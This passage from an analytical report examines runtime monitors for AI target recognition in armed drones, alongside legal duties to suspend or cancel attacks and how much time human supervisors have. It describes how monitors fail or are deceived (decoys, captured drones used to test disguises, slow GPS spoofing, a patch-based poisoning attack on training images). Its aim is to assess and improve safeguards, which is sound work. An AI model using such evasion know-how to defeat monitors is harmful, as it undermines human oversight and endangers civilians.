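In one picture, the detector labelled a giraffe a horse with a confidence of 0.96, because it had a class for horses and none for giraffes. PLUM ranked the giraffe among the least familiar 0.2% of objects, but it did not flag a zebra, which looks much more like a horse. That is worrying for weapons, because a tracked excavator may resemble a tank about as closely as a zebra resembles a horse.

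These are good results for a method that needs no retraining, but they may overstate its performance. The unfamiliar objects came from different photo collections, and in one of the tests on everyday photographs, PLUM could partly tell the collections apart using only patches of background with no object in them. In the same test, it did worst on the smallest objects, and a distant vehicle may fill only a few pixels of a drone's picture. Other recent methods do no better on a different kind of test. In *TriScore* (2026), the new method and two strong rivals each failed to flag about half of the unfamiliar objects, averaged over four sets of small images.

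### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

PLUM sets its threshold by conformal prediction, a way of calibrating a monitor so that it comes with a guarantee. Engineers set aside n familiar objects and calculate a familiarity score r_i for each. A new object with the score S then gets a rank:

u = (1 + number of reference scores r_i ≤ S) / (n + 1)

If the monitor raises an alarm whenever u is at most 0.05, then on average no more than 5% of familiar objects will trigger it. This holds for any recogniser and scoring method, but only if the new object and the reference objects are exchangeable, meaning that the new object's score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking.

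The same idea can produce a set of labels instead of an alarm. Engineers measure how badly each reference object fits its correct label, sort the n results from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. For a new object, the system lists every label that fits at least that well. The list contains the correct label with a probability of at least 1 − α, so a drone could be programmed to hold its fire unless "tank" is the only label on the list.

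The alarm is guaranteed only to limit false alarms. It can still miss a strange object that falls in the middle of the ranking, as the zebra did.

Both guarantees are also averages. If the reference set contains 950 tanks and 50 tractors, the system can list the correct label for 95% of objects while omitting it for every tractor. Calibrating each group separately addresses this. When Lee and colleagues used a single threshold for all road objects, the false-alarm rate ranged from 0% to 37% depending on an object's size and position. With separate calibration, it ranged from about 3% to 6%. Separate calibration takes more data, however, because the lowest possible u is 1/(n + 1). A monitor with a threshold of 1% therefore cannot raise an alarm in a group with fewer than 99 reference objects.

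The most serious problem in war is that exchangeability can end overnight. If the reference pictures show tanks in summer, the guarantee lapses when it snows or when the enemy welds metal cages over the turrets to stop drones, and the formula does not detect either change.

### Disagreement between models and sensors

Engineers can also train several models separately and compare their outputs. If model m gives the confidences p_m and the average over M models is p̄, a common measure of disagreement is

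D = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m), where H(p) = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

H is large when the confidence is spread over several classes. Suppose three of five models give "tank" 95% and the other two give it 5%, with each model giving the rest to "tractor". The average for "tank" is 59% and D is about 0.48. If all five models give "tank" 59%, the average is the same but D is zero. Disagreement between the models suggests that their training did not prepare them for this object, while agreement on 59% suggests that the picture is ambiguous and that flying closer might resolve it.

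A small drone may not have the computing power to run five models. Monte Carlo dropout, which needs less computing power, runs one network repeatedly with a random part of it switched off each time and measures how much the outputs vary. Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, applied it to recognising landmines and unexploded ordnance, but only as a proof of concept on simulated data.

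Agreement between models is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. If two models each err on 5% of objects and the errors are independent, both err on 0.25%. If four-fifths of one model's errors are also errors of the other, both err on 4%, which is 16 times as many. According to *GURU* (2026), the nuclear industry has the same concern about its control software, because identical copies contain identical faults, and the established defence is to use different designs. Five models trained to recognise objects from the same summer photographs are likely to fail together in snow. A radar or thermal camera is a better check because it measures something other than visible light.

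Monitors that rely on the recogniser's internals can share its blind spots. Lee and colleagues' distance method missed 37% of unfamiliar objects in everyday photographs when they applied it to the features that PLUM normally uses. It missed 95% when they applied it just before the final scores, because by then the network had discarded much of what made those objects unusual.

Checking a model's output against known physical facts partly avoids this problem. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, warn that a model can report low uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs even when it is wrong. Their aircraft landing system therefore also checks the model's output against the known shape of the runway. The model estimates where the runway's corners are in the image, and the system calculates which aircraft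 position would fit them best. If the corners still don't match the runway's shape, the system rejects the result. A weapon could make a cruder check of this kind. A tank's hull is about seven metres long, so if the camera and a laser rangefinder together measure a supposed tank's hull as three metres long, either the identification or the measurement is wrong.

### Drift and the cumulative-sum test

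One odd frame may mean little, but a long run of slightly odd frames can show that conditions have changed. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the excess. If x_t is the distance score at time t, the monitor calculates

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + x_t − k)

and raises an alarm when C_t exceeds a limit h. Engineers set k slightly above the normal score, so that in normal conditions the sum keeps falling back towards zero. With a normal score of 1, k at 1.5 and h at 5, a lasting rise to 2.5 triggers the alarm on the sixth reading, and a rise to 4 on the third.

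Khushivant (2026), in *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection*, tested CUSUM on vibration data from 18 real flights of a six-rotor drone. The propellers were intact on six flights, and on the other twelve one blade had 5% or 10% damage. CUSUM detected the damage on all twelve, after an average of about 21 seconds. But it also eventually raised an alarm on all six healthy flights, so its alarms would not help a supervisor tell a damaged drone from a healthy one. Raising the threshold h would reduce false alarms but delay detection.

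Khushivant's preferred method compares each 1.3-second stretch of data with statistical models of healthy and damaged flight. When it took a majority vote over a whole flight, it identified all twelve damaged drones and wrongly flagged one of the six healthy ones. But that vote comes too late for a single-use munition, and with only six healthy flights the false-alarm rate is very uncertain. For individual stretches, catching 80% of the damage meant false alarms on 20% of the healthy data, and catching 90% meant false alarms on 46%. The paper also reports that the method catches 93% of the larger damage and 81% of the smaller at a false-alarm rate of 5%, but these figures are hard to reconcile with the others, and planning around them would be unwise.

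### Handing control to something simpler

Runtime assurance connects the monitor to the controls, so that an alarm changes what the machine does even if nobody is watching. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the classic design, called Simplex, which has three parts. A complex controller does the job well but comes with no guarantee. A simple controller can only do something safe, such as halt. The monitor switches control between them. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the simple controller only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again. Engineers can therefore make it simple enough to verify.

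*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) applies this to self-driving cars. In the earlier design it builds on, a learned system drives while a verified program checks laser scans for obstacles. The program is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm, so a more distant obstacle must be taller for detection to be certain. If the learned system misses an obstacle, the program stops the car. In the new version, the program first sends the learned system the limits that its plan would break and requests a new plan. It overrides the learned system only if the new plan breaks them too.

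The laser program detects obstacles but doesn't identify them. A weapon has to tell a tank from a tractor, and no simple program can verify that it has done so correctly. But some stop conditions only require detecting that something is there. The rule "Hold fire if anything the size of a person is moving within 200 metres" doesn't require the software to recognise a child, though it will sometimes stop an attack because of an animal.

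A car that halts is usually fairly safe. An armed drone that has not yet fired can use the same fallback as for a lost link: lock its weapon and circle over empty ground. After launch, the fallback depends on the munition:

- A guided missile or diving drone can steer towards an empty place that the planners chose beforehand.
- If its fuze allows, it can disarm, although the body still hits the ground at speed and leaves explosives there.
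- It can destroy itself in the air if the debris would do less harm than the strike.
- An unguided bomb has no fallback, so its monitor must act before release.

Bansal and colleagues' safety proof assumes that the system always has a safe action that leads to a state where another safe action is available. A diving drone has no such action after its latest abort time. Suppose it dives at 60 metres a second, needs 150 metres to pull out, and its monitor takes half a second to respond. The drone covers 30 metres in that half-second, so even a correct alarm comes too late unless the monitor detects the problem at least 180 metres from the target, three seconds before impact.

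Engineers also have to build in the right limits. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier work focuses mostly on protecting the vehicle, for example from collisions, and less on limits on the mission, such as areas the vehicle must not enter. A drone with only the first kind of protection could avoid collisions and still fly to the wrong village. In the ICRC's view, technical features of this kind do not by themselves fulfil the duty to take all feasible precautions.

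### A test of three monitors together

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested a combination of monitors on a vision model that finds runways for landing aircraft. The first monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the range the designers had planned for. The second compared each picture's brightness, colour saturation, detail and number of edges with those of the training images. The third compared values inside the model with those from earlier correct detections.

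The test used 2,212 computer-generated pictures of 79 runways that the model had not seen in training, and the model made an error on about 20% of the pictures. The three monitors together rejected 48% of the pictures with errors, but they also rejected 39% of the pictures that the model had got right, which amounted to 31% of all pictures. Together, the monitors caught more errors than any one of them did alone, but only about three-quarters as many as they would have caught if no two had flagged the same error.

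The researchers then degraded the pictures. In the heaviest fog, the picture-quality monitor caught nearly all the errors, but only because it rejected about 95% of the pictures, most of which the model would have handled correctly. With medium blur, it rejected every picture. In effect, the monitor prevented the model from being used in bad visibility. That is acceptable if the tanks will still be there when visibility improves, but it gives an enemy with smoke generators an easy defence.

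The monitors missed many failures caused by other kinds of damage. With medium frosted-glass blur, the model failed on 39% of pictures, and the picture-quality monitor caught about a sixth of the failures. With the heaviest noise, the model failed on 82% of pictures, and the monitor of its internal values caught about 6% of the failures, presumably because the noise distorted those values too. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors that reject this many good pictures are not yet ready for safety-critical use.

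### Military evidence and deception

These civilian experiments on roads, runways and propellers show how the methods work and how they fail. But their detection rates don't carry over to a weapon that searches for camouflaged vehicles through smoke while an enemy tries to fool it.

*AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes an experiment on tampering with training data. An enemy could add a small coloured patch to some training images and label the vehicles in them as trucks, so that the trained model later labels a tank with the same patch as a truck. Large public collections of military images are scarce, so the team assembled 1,456 pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks.

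The attack changed at most about half of the labels it targeted. Reaching that level required tampering with 40% of the training images, which also made the model noticeably worse overall. The team's detector gave a tampered image a higher anomaly score than a clean one about 94% of the time. PaDiM, a method from factory inspection, did so 54% of the time, little better than chance. The detector is meant to screen images before training, so its result doesn't show how well it would detect an unfamiliar vehicle while a weapon is in flight. PaDiM's result suggests that a monitor that has performed well in civilian use needs to be tested again on military images.

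Deception can also defeat a monitor that works as designed. A good inflatable tank resembles the training images, so it will receive a normal familiarity score. An enemy who captures an intact drone with unencrypted memory, like some of those that fell in Zaporizhzhia, can test disguises against its monitor at leisure. *CITADEL* (2026) describes a jamming detector for industrial radio networks that gives three anomaly scores equal weight, because if one score dominated, an attacker would only have to suppress that one.

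False satellite signals can fool the position monitor along with the navigation system. If the drone has a second means of navigation, the monitor can raise an alarm when the two position estimates drift apart. An enemy can shift the false position slowly enough to keep each difference small, but CUSUM is well suited to detecting such gradual shifts.

### Poor links and swarms

If the monitoring software runs on the ground, it needs data from the drone. Over a link that carries 10 kilobits a second, a 30-kilobyte picture takes 24 seconds to arrive, while a 100-byte status message takes less than a tenth of a second. Over a link this slow, the drone has to do most of the monitoring itself and send only summaries. But if its software misses people beside a tank, the summary will omit them. A picture of each proposed target, even a small one, is worth some delay because a person can check it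 independently.

When jamming cuts the link completely, the supervisor's display may still show a normal situation from before the link was lost. The display should therefore show how old the information is.

Drones in a swarm can together cause harm that better sensors on each drone would not detect. Suppose eight drones are each allowed to attack armoured vehicles on the roads out of a village, and each checks that civilians have another road open. If all eight strike within a minute, they may block every road, even though each drone's data would look normal. Mistakes can also spread between drones. If one drone reports a tractor as a tank and the others lower their thresholds in response, they may all confirm the error.

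*Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) mentions a version of Simplex for groups, in which each member runs its own safety mechanism and the group's safety follows from how these mechanisms interact. This suits rules that engineers can split into local ones, such as keeping a minimum distance from neighbours. A rule such as "leave one road open" is harder to split, because each drone has to know what the others are about to do. Some component has to track the whole swarm, and jamming can cut that component off. Planners can reduce the problem by giving each drone a separate road and a fixed number of strikes, but this makes the swarm less flexible. The ICRC points out that users can predict a complex swarm's behaviour only in terms of probabilities, and concludes that swarms based on machine learning would probably be indiscriminate by nature.

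### Whether explanations help

Another approach is to have the system explain its outputs. Wood and Rebera call explainable AI the most technologically demanding response to opacity and note that it has particularly strong support in medicine and the military. They add that an explanation's usefulness depends on the user and the task.

The usual explanations of a recogniser's output seem to offer little to a supervisor watching a drone close in on its target. A common type, the heat map, highlights the parts of the picture that most affected the output. If the recogniser mistakes a tractor for a tank, the map may highlight the tractor's body and wheels. A map for a real tank would highlight the vehicle too, so the supervisor learns almost nothing about whether the label is right. The map can also misrepresent what drove the output, because it is produced by a further calculation. The plain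 picture is more useful, because many people can recognise a tractor at a glance.

A heat map helps more when it highlights something clearly irrelevant, such as the snow behind the vehicle. But testers can look for such errors before the attack, over thousands of pictures and without time pressure, and planners can then avoid using the drones in snow. During the attack, it may be quicker to show the supervisor the three training images most similar to the target. If all three show tanks in a desert and the drone is looking at a farmyard in winter, the supervisor can spot the mismatch without knowing anything about neural networks.

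The case for explanations is stronger in decision-support systems, where an analyst may have hours to check them. If the software recommends a building as a target because of an intercepted call and an address in a register, the analyst can check whether the call really came from there and how old the register is. These checks are possible because the explanation refers to evidence outside the model.

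An armed force that wants supervisors to rely on explanations in the last half-minute of an attack should first test the explanations under that time limit. The testers could plant errors among the targets, then show one group of supervisors only the picture and another group the picture with the explanation. They would need to count the errors each group caught and the lawful strikes it stopped by mistake.

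## Deciding whether unexpected behaviour requires a stop

Suppose one of the battalion's drones leaves its search pattern, circles a barn twice and begins to track something behind it. The supervisor has never seen a drone do this. Article 57(2)(b) does not directly cover this case, because strange behaviour by a machine is not among its three grounds for cancelling or suspending an attack.

Unexpected behaviour can still be evidence that the target is unlawful, that the checks the commander relied on are unreliable, or that nobody can limit the weapon's effects any more. Each can require a stop, but on a different legal basis.

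### An unlawful target comes to light

In the simplest case, the supervisor looks at the picture because the drone is circling, and sees a combine harvester behind the barn. One of the triggers then applies, just as it would have if the drone had flown normally.

An attack on the right target can also become unlawful. Suppose the drone is tracking a real tank, but a steering fault has put its last two passes 40 metres off course, and several families are sheltering in a house 40 metres from the tank. The drone may well miss, so the expected civilian harm has risen and the anticipated advantage has fallen. A supervisor who checks only whether the object is a tank will overlook these changes.

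### The verification no longer holds

Most unexpected behaviour is less clear. For example, a supervisor may see a grey shape through dust while its label flips between "tank" and "tractor". Nothing shows that the target is unlawful. But the commander approved the attack because the recogniser had rarely made mistakes in tests, and the flipping label suggests that conditions now differ from those in the tests.

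The presumption of civilian status is of limited help when the supervisor doubts whether the shape is a tank or a tractor. Under Article 50(1), anyone whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. The presumption for objects in Article 52(3) is narrower, applying only when there is doubt about whether a normally civilian object is in military use. Its wording does not clearly cover doubt about what the object is.

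The duty to verify the target is a better basis for a stop. Sari argues that it applies to the particular object and lasts until the engagement begins. Under the Norwegian military manual, which Sari cites, attackers who lose sight of a person must identify them again. The situation is much like that when a drone loses a tank behind a barn and then locks onto a vehicle on the other side, so the supervisor has to check the vehicle if they can. The ICRC's view that attackers must keep their information up to date during the attack leads to the same result.

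### Nobody can limit the weapon's effects

Article 51(4)(c) prohibits attacks by means whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires. Article 57(2)(b) does not list this inability as a reason to cancel an attack, but the prohibition itself requires the attack to stop once a commander learns that the weapon is out of control.

It is harder to tell when surprising behaviour amounts to a loss of control. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2023) reviewed states' positions, held an expert workshop, and found that the law sets no maximum failure rate and no explicit standard of predictability. The United States takes a fairly permissive view, under which a commander need not know when or where a weapon will strike, as long as it uses force only against targets that fit its profile and only within a set area. A drone that circles a barn inside its area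 meets that standard. If it leaves the area and keeps searching for targets, the attack is no longer justified even under this view.

One wrong match inside the area is weaker evidence for stopping the attack, since the commander expected the recogniser to make some mistakes. It becomes more serious if nobody can tell what caused it. The ICRC considers it indiscriminate to activate a weapon without knowing which objects other than enemy military vehicles could trigger a strike. If a commander cannot lawfully activate a weapon without that knowledge, they presumably cannot lawfully leave it running without it either.

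### What an alarm proves

An illustrative calculation shows how much doubt an alarm should create. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the drones' intended strikes would hit the wrong object, and that a runtime monitor raises an alarm on 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. Out of 10,000 strikes, 100 would be wrong, and the monitor flags 90 of these. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 right ones. An alarm is therefore correct in 90 cases out of 585, or about 15% of the time:

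P(wrong | alarm) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15

Most alarms are false even though the monitor is fairly good, because correct strikes are much more common than wrong ones. The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how often strikes are wrong. If 1 strike in 10 is wrong in dusty conditions, 67% of alarms in those conditions are correct.

A 15% chance of a mistake does not make unlawfulness "apparent", whether the word means that the attacker knows of it or that any competent person would, so the alarm alone does not require the commander to cancel. But the alarm has raised that chance from 1%, and states disagree about how much doubt an attacker may accept. Among the national standards that Sari collects, Norway's allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, which 85% easily satisfies. France and Spain require "reasonable certainty",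 which 85% may not satisfy. The United Kingdom gives the target the benefit of the doubt only where doubt is "substantial", and the United States requires a good-faith belief. Sari thinks looking for a fixed threshold is a mistake, because the certainty needed depends on the military advantage and on the harm a misidentification would do.

Even if 85% confidence is enough to attack, the attacker must still do everything feasible to verify the target. If a check is easy, the attacker has to make it. The law can therefore require a pause when it does not yet require a cancellation.

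Suppose a supervisor examines each flagged object with a thermal camera and judges 95% of them correctly, whether they are right or wrong. For the same 10,000 strikes, the options compare as follows:

| Response to alarms | Wrong strikes that go ahead | Lawful strikes lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 100 | 0 |
| Cancel every time | 10 | 495 |
| Pause and check | About 15 | About 25 |

If the supervisor rejects the object, the chance that it is the wrong one rises to 78%, and probably none of these national standards would allow the strike. If the supervisor accepts it, the chance falls to about 1%, roughly where it was before the alarm. These figures assume that the supervisor and the monitor make independent mistakes, which is less likely if both rely on the same dusty picture.

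### Commanders who did not look or did not understand

Suppose the drone destroys a milk lorry after its label for the lorry has switched back and forth for two minutes. In one case, the commander had a working video feed but had given the supervisor another job. In another, the commander watched the screen throughout but did not know that a switching label was a warning. Can either commander say that nothing became apparent that required a stop?

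If Sassòli and Quintin are right that the duty to cancel arises only when the attacker is fully aware, neither commander breached it. On its own, that reading would let commanders avoid the duty by not monitoring the attack. Whether this leaves a gap in the law depends on the attacker's other duties.

The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a non-binding guide to the law on cyber operations, interprets the duty of constant care as requiring situational awareness at all times. The same reasoning suggests that a commander who has a feed and a supervisor must use them unless they are urgently needed elsewhere. But the duty is too general to settle who must watch what if, for example, the battalion has one supervisor for twelve drones. SIPRI reports that states also disagree about whether the rules on precautions require real-time human involvement.

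The duty to verify is more specific. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign concluded, in a passage Sari cites, that commanders must direct their forces to use available technical means to identify targets properly during operations. The ICRC's 1987 Commentary calls for even greater caution when the attacker has no direct view of the objective. Under either standard, a supervisor who ignored a working feed would be hard to excuse. But the duty covers only what is feasible, and watching the feed may not have been feasible if the supervisor was busy evacuating the wounded. The duty is also addressed to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and a supervisor who came on shift after activation neither planned the attack nor decided on it. The British manual extends responsibility to anyone with discretion over how to carry out the attack, and an abort button arguably gives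 a supervisor that discretion.

Due diligence is a standard of care that requires best efforts towards a result but does not guarantee it. According to SIPRI, states and experts seem to agree that an incident does not violate the law if nobody intended or foresaw the error and the party had taken due care. The commander who ignored the feed did not mean to hit a milk lorry, but can hardly claim to have taken due care. The exact standard is unclear, and states use terms such as "accident", "malfunction" and "technical error" without a settled meaning. Not every mistake is a breach of due diligence. In the illustrative example, about 15 wrong strikes in 10,000 go ahead even with a monitor and a careful supervisor.

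Several participants in SIPRI's workshop thought that users do not need deep knowledge of how a weapon's software works, but should know what the weapon may attack, which conditions affect it, how and when they can intervene, and what risk of error it carries. By that standard, the commander who watched but did not understand need not know why a label flips, but should know that the flip is a warning. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* suggests that "appropriate care", a phrase from an international political declaration on military AI, similarly means making conscious decisions, specific to the context, that draw on the system's function and the commander's training with it.

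Arguing that nobody could have understood the weapon may weaken a commander's defence, because the ICRC regards the use of such a weapon as indiscriminate. But a commander whose instructors taught that label flips were harmless may have acted reasonably, in which case the failure lies with the armed force.

Another way to close the gap would be to treat a fact as "apparent" whenever a reasonable supervisor would have noticed it. Judges used a similar test for target status in the case against the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić, asking whether the attacker could reasonably have believed, on the information available, that the object was contributing to military action. Criminal law also has the doctrine of command responsibility, which makes commanders answerable for crimes by subordinates that they knew or should have known about. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons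 and Command Responsibility*, devote a section to this test of knowledge. But a drone is not obviously a subordinate, and some experts whom SIPRI cites warn against importing mental elements from criminal law into the rules on attacks.

The broader reading of "apparent" is probably unnecessary in most cases. A commander who ignores a working feed without good reason breaches other precautionary duties, and the state is responsible for that breach however "apparent" is read. The case for the broader reading is strongest when a commander orders the feed switched off to avoid finding out, because commanders should not benefit from deliberate ignorance. If the weapon never had a feed, as with the drones that struck Zaporizhzhia, the argument is mostly about the decision to launch.

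### Reasons not to stop

Pausing an attack can also get people killed. Suppose something behind the barn is shelling one of the battalion's platoons. A three-minute pause would give it three more minutes to fire. The risk to the attacker's own forces affects what is feasible, as do the target's importance and urgency, which the ICRC's *Precautions in attack* mentions. The commander may therefore have to accept a quicker check, such as radioing the platoon to ask what is shooting at it while the drone flies on. But the danger to the platoon does not justify hitting something the supervisor can see is a tractor, and destroying it would not help the platoon.

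When a missile is 20 seconds from a ship, pausing amounts to cancelling, because the crew may not get another chance to fire. If the object is 85% likely to be a missile, holding fire could easily be the worse choice. Over open sea, the alarm may be even weaker evidence of a mistake, since few civilian objects fly like an anti-ship missile. If only 1 engagement in 10,000 is wrong, an alarm from the same monitor is correct about 0.2% of the time. An alarm that identifies a particular civilian object, such as by an airliner's transponder signal, deserves much more weight.

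An enemy can also learn to provoke stops. If tank crews discover that a striped net sets off the monitor and put one over every tank, the monitor will flag every lawful target as well as 90% of the wrong ones. Wrong targets will then account for 0.9% of alarms, slightly less than the 1% error rate without any monitor. The commander may reasonably disregard such an alarm, but has lost a safeguard and needs another, such as a radar check.

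Placing civilians beside the tanks to provoke a stop is unlawful, but under Article 51(8) the enemy's violation does not release the attacker from the duty to take precautions. The attacker still has to count those civilians when weighing the expected harm.

### Continue, suspend or cancel

These responses assume that a command can still reach the weapon in time.

| Situation | Response | Reason |
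|---|---|---|
| The drone takes a strange route, but the picture clearly shows a tank with nobody near it | Continue | The target is lawful and the expected harm has not changed |
| The label flips between "tank" and "tractor", and a delay would cost little | Suspend and check | The verification is in doubt and a check is feasible |
| A second sensor also indicates a tractor | Cancel the strike | The target is now more likely to be unlawful than lawful |
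| The tank is real, but poor steering endangers people in a nearby house | Suspend and reassess, and cancel if the harm would be excessive | The expected harm and the anticipated advantage have both changed |
| A general alarm sounds seconds before a missile would hit a ship, and nothing points to a civilian aircraft | Continue | A pause would amount to cancelling, and the evidence still favours a missile |
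| The drone has left its area and is still searching for targets | Cancel the mission | Its user can no longer limit its effects |
| The supervisor sees that the target is a school bus carrying children | Cancel, whatever the military cost | The target is plainly unlawful |

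## How much time a supervisor has

A supervisor can suspend or cancel a strike only if the command reaches the weapon before its latest abort time. Planners can work out beforehand whether that is realistic.

### The time budget

Suppose a drone fires a missile that takes 40 seconds to reach a tank, and the missile can no longer steer away in the last 8. The picture takes 2 seconds to reach the supervisor, and a command takes 2 seconds to get back. If T is the time to impact, A the final stretch in which an abort no longer works, and d₁ and d₂ the two delays, the supervisor has

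H = T − A − d₁ − d₂ = 40 − 8 − 2 − 2 = 28 seconds

In that time, the supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and act. If these steps take 8, 12, 9 and 5 seconds, the supervisor needs 34 seconds, 6 more than are available. The command then reaches the missile 2 seconds before impact, when the missile can no longer turn.

The supervisor has the full 28 seconds only if the danger is visible at launch. If a bus turns into the road 15 seconds later, 13 seconds are left. A very quick supervisor who needs only 20 seconds can protect people who appear in the first 8 seconds of the flight, but not those who appear in the remaining 32.

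Planners should also allow more time than the average response takes. If response times average 20 seconds and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 seconds, about one response in six takes longer than 28 seconds.

A loitering munition may circle for two hours, which gives its supervisor plenty of time to study the area. If it then dives from 900 metres away at 60 metres a second, it hits in 15 seconds. If it needs the last 150 metres to pull out and the link takes half a second each way, the supervisor has 11.5 seconds to call off the attack, possibly after two uneventful hours.

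A close-in gun on a ship leaves even less time. If a missile approaches at 300 metres a second and the gun opens fire at 1,500 metres, the missile is 5 seconds from the ship. The ICRC notes that supervisors of these guns can intervene, but only someone who already knows that the object isn't a missile is likely to do so in 5 seconds, and nobody can recall the shells already fired. If the radar first detects the object at 15 kilometres, the crew has 45 seconds before the gun opens fire. Most of the useful supervision has to happen during those 45 seconds or before anyone switches on the automatic mode.

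### Taking over from a machine

The largest set of measurements of how fast people step in comes from automated driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies in which drivers took back control of a car. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average, but the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers were faster when the situation was urgent and slower when they were holding a phone or looking at something other than the road.

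People take longer when nothing seems urgent. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people riding in a simulated automated car at 70 miles an hour to take over without time pressure, and they took between about 2 and 26 seconds. Drivers can also take the wheel before they are fully in control. In a simulator study by Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), drivers who had been looking away from the road needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

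In a later review of 51 experiments, Weaver and DeLucia (2022) found that other tasks made takeovers worse, especially tasks that used the same senses or skills as driving. Giving drivers extra information during the takeover made no measurable difference, which suggests that a better display may not help a supervisor who reacts late.

These figures help estimate how long a supervisor needs to notice a problem and act, but they are of little use for estimating how long it takes to understand the problem and decide what to do. Most of the drivers got an explicit alarm and could see a familiar road. A weapon supervisor may get no alarm and has to judge whether a grey shape is a tank and whether the people near it make the strike unlawful. Armed forces can select and train supervisors, and pressing an abort button is easier than steering. Still, a planner who allowed 2.7 seconds for the supervisor's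 whole task would be relying on a figure for a much simpler one.

### Watching for hours

Drivers in these experiments usually waited minutes for something to happen, while the supervisor of a loitering munition may wait for hours. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied long watches in the 1940s because radar operators were missing submarines. His volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and reported its occasional jumps of twice the usual distance. They missed about 15% of these in the first half-hour and more than 25% in each half-hour after that.

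McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, found that performance declined over time because people became more reluctant to report a signal, less able to distinguish it from the background and more prone to lapses of attention. A louder alarm may help with the lapses, but it won't make a tired person better at distinguishing a tank from a tractor.

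Both experiments used dull, artificial tasks, and a supervisor watching a live picture with people's lives at stake may stay alert for longer. But real warning signs may also be much rarer than Mackworth's double jumps. Shorter shifts are the obvious answer, but information can be lost at each handover, as happened on USS Gettysburg.

People who only monitor a system can also lose track of the situation while watching it. Endsley and Kiris (1995) had volunteers make navigation decisions with the help of a program that then failed. Those who had left everything to the program understood the situation less well and took longer to decide after the failure. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments and also found that more automation improved routine performance but people coped worse when it failed, particularly if the machine had been choosing actions and not just analysing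 information.

The effect may not be universal. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) did not find this trade-off among professional operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator. Good training and a whole control-room team may offset much of the effect. An armed force that wants to rely on that result should test its own crews with failures they don't expect.

### How many systems one person can supervise

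The usual formula comes from robotics. If a machine can run unattended for a neglect time NT, and each check takes an interaction time IT, one person can supervise

N = NT / IT + 1

One supervisor can handle up to five drones if each has a neglect time of 120 seconds and an interaction time of 30 seconds. After checking one drone, the supervisor has 120 seconds to check the other four before the first needs attention again.

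The formula leaves out the time it takes to remember what each drone was doing. If this adds 10 seconds to every check, the answer drops to four drones. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added such delays to a simulation of drone control. Predicted capacity fell by up to 67%, which would reduce five drones to fewer than two. Most of the drop came from the time operators took to notice that a drone needed them. Even when the drones were highly automated and the operator only had to handle exceptions, predicted capacity fell by 36%.

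A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the drones need the supervisor one at a time. Suppose all five have just fired, each response takes 20 seconds and the time budget is 28 seconds. If two alarms sound together, the supervisor finishes with the first after 20 seconds and the second after 40, which is 12 seconds too late. If all five sound together, the supervisor still responds to only one in time.

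Drones that run the same software and fly through the same dust are likely to raise alarms together. If alarms were independent and each of the five drones raised one every ten minutes on average, there would be only about an 8% chance that a second drone would raise an alarm within 12 seconds of the first, too soon for the supervisor to handle both. One supervisor per five drones may therefore be enough on ordinary days but far too few when several drones raise alarms at once, which is when supervision matters most.

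Recent experiments give more reason to think that one person can control a swarm than that one person can check its targets. In *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), Adams, Hamell and Walker studied one swarm commander in field exercises run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The commander completed the missions, although the estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload. But the study covered one trained person directing groups of robots, and it doesn't show that the commander could have inspected each robot's proposed target and stopped attacks on the wrong ones in time.

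Abioye, Naiseh and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing this in *The Effect of Data Visualisation Quality and Task Density on Human-Swarm Interaction*, in which 120 people used a simulated swarm to find casualties within a time limit. Some could request high-quality pictures, while others had only poor ones. Those with access to better pictures had a higher workload and trusted the swarm more, but did not correctly identify significantly more casualties. The participants were not military crews, and finding casualties differs from vetoing strikes, but the result suggests that better pictures may help little if supervisors don't have time to use them.

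### USS Vincennes, 1988

Three well-documented air-defence cases show how crews have used the time they had. Two involved friendly military aircraft, so they are evidence about supervision but not about the duty to spare civilians. In the third, the crew shot down an airliner.

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The captain authorised the shot using information from Aegis, the ship's computerised combat system. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), he decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after he first learned of the aircraft as a possible threat. That is more than six times the 34 seconds in the example above.

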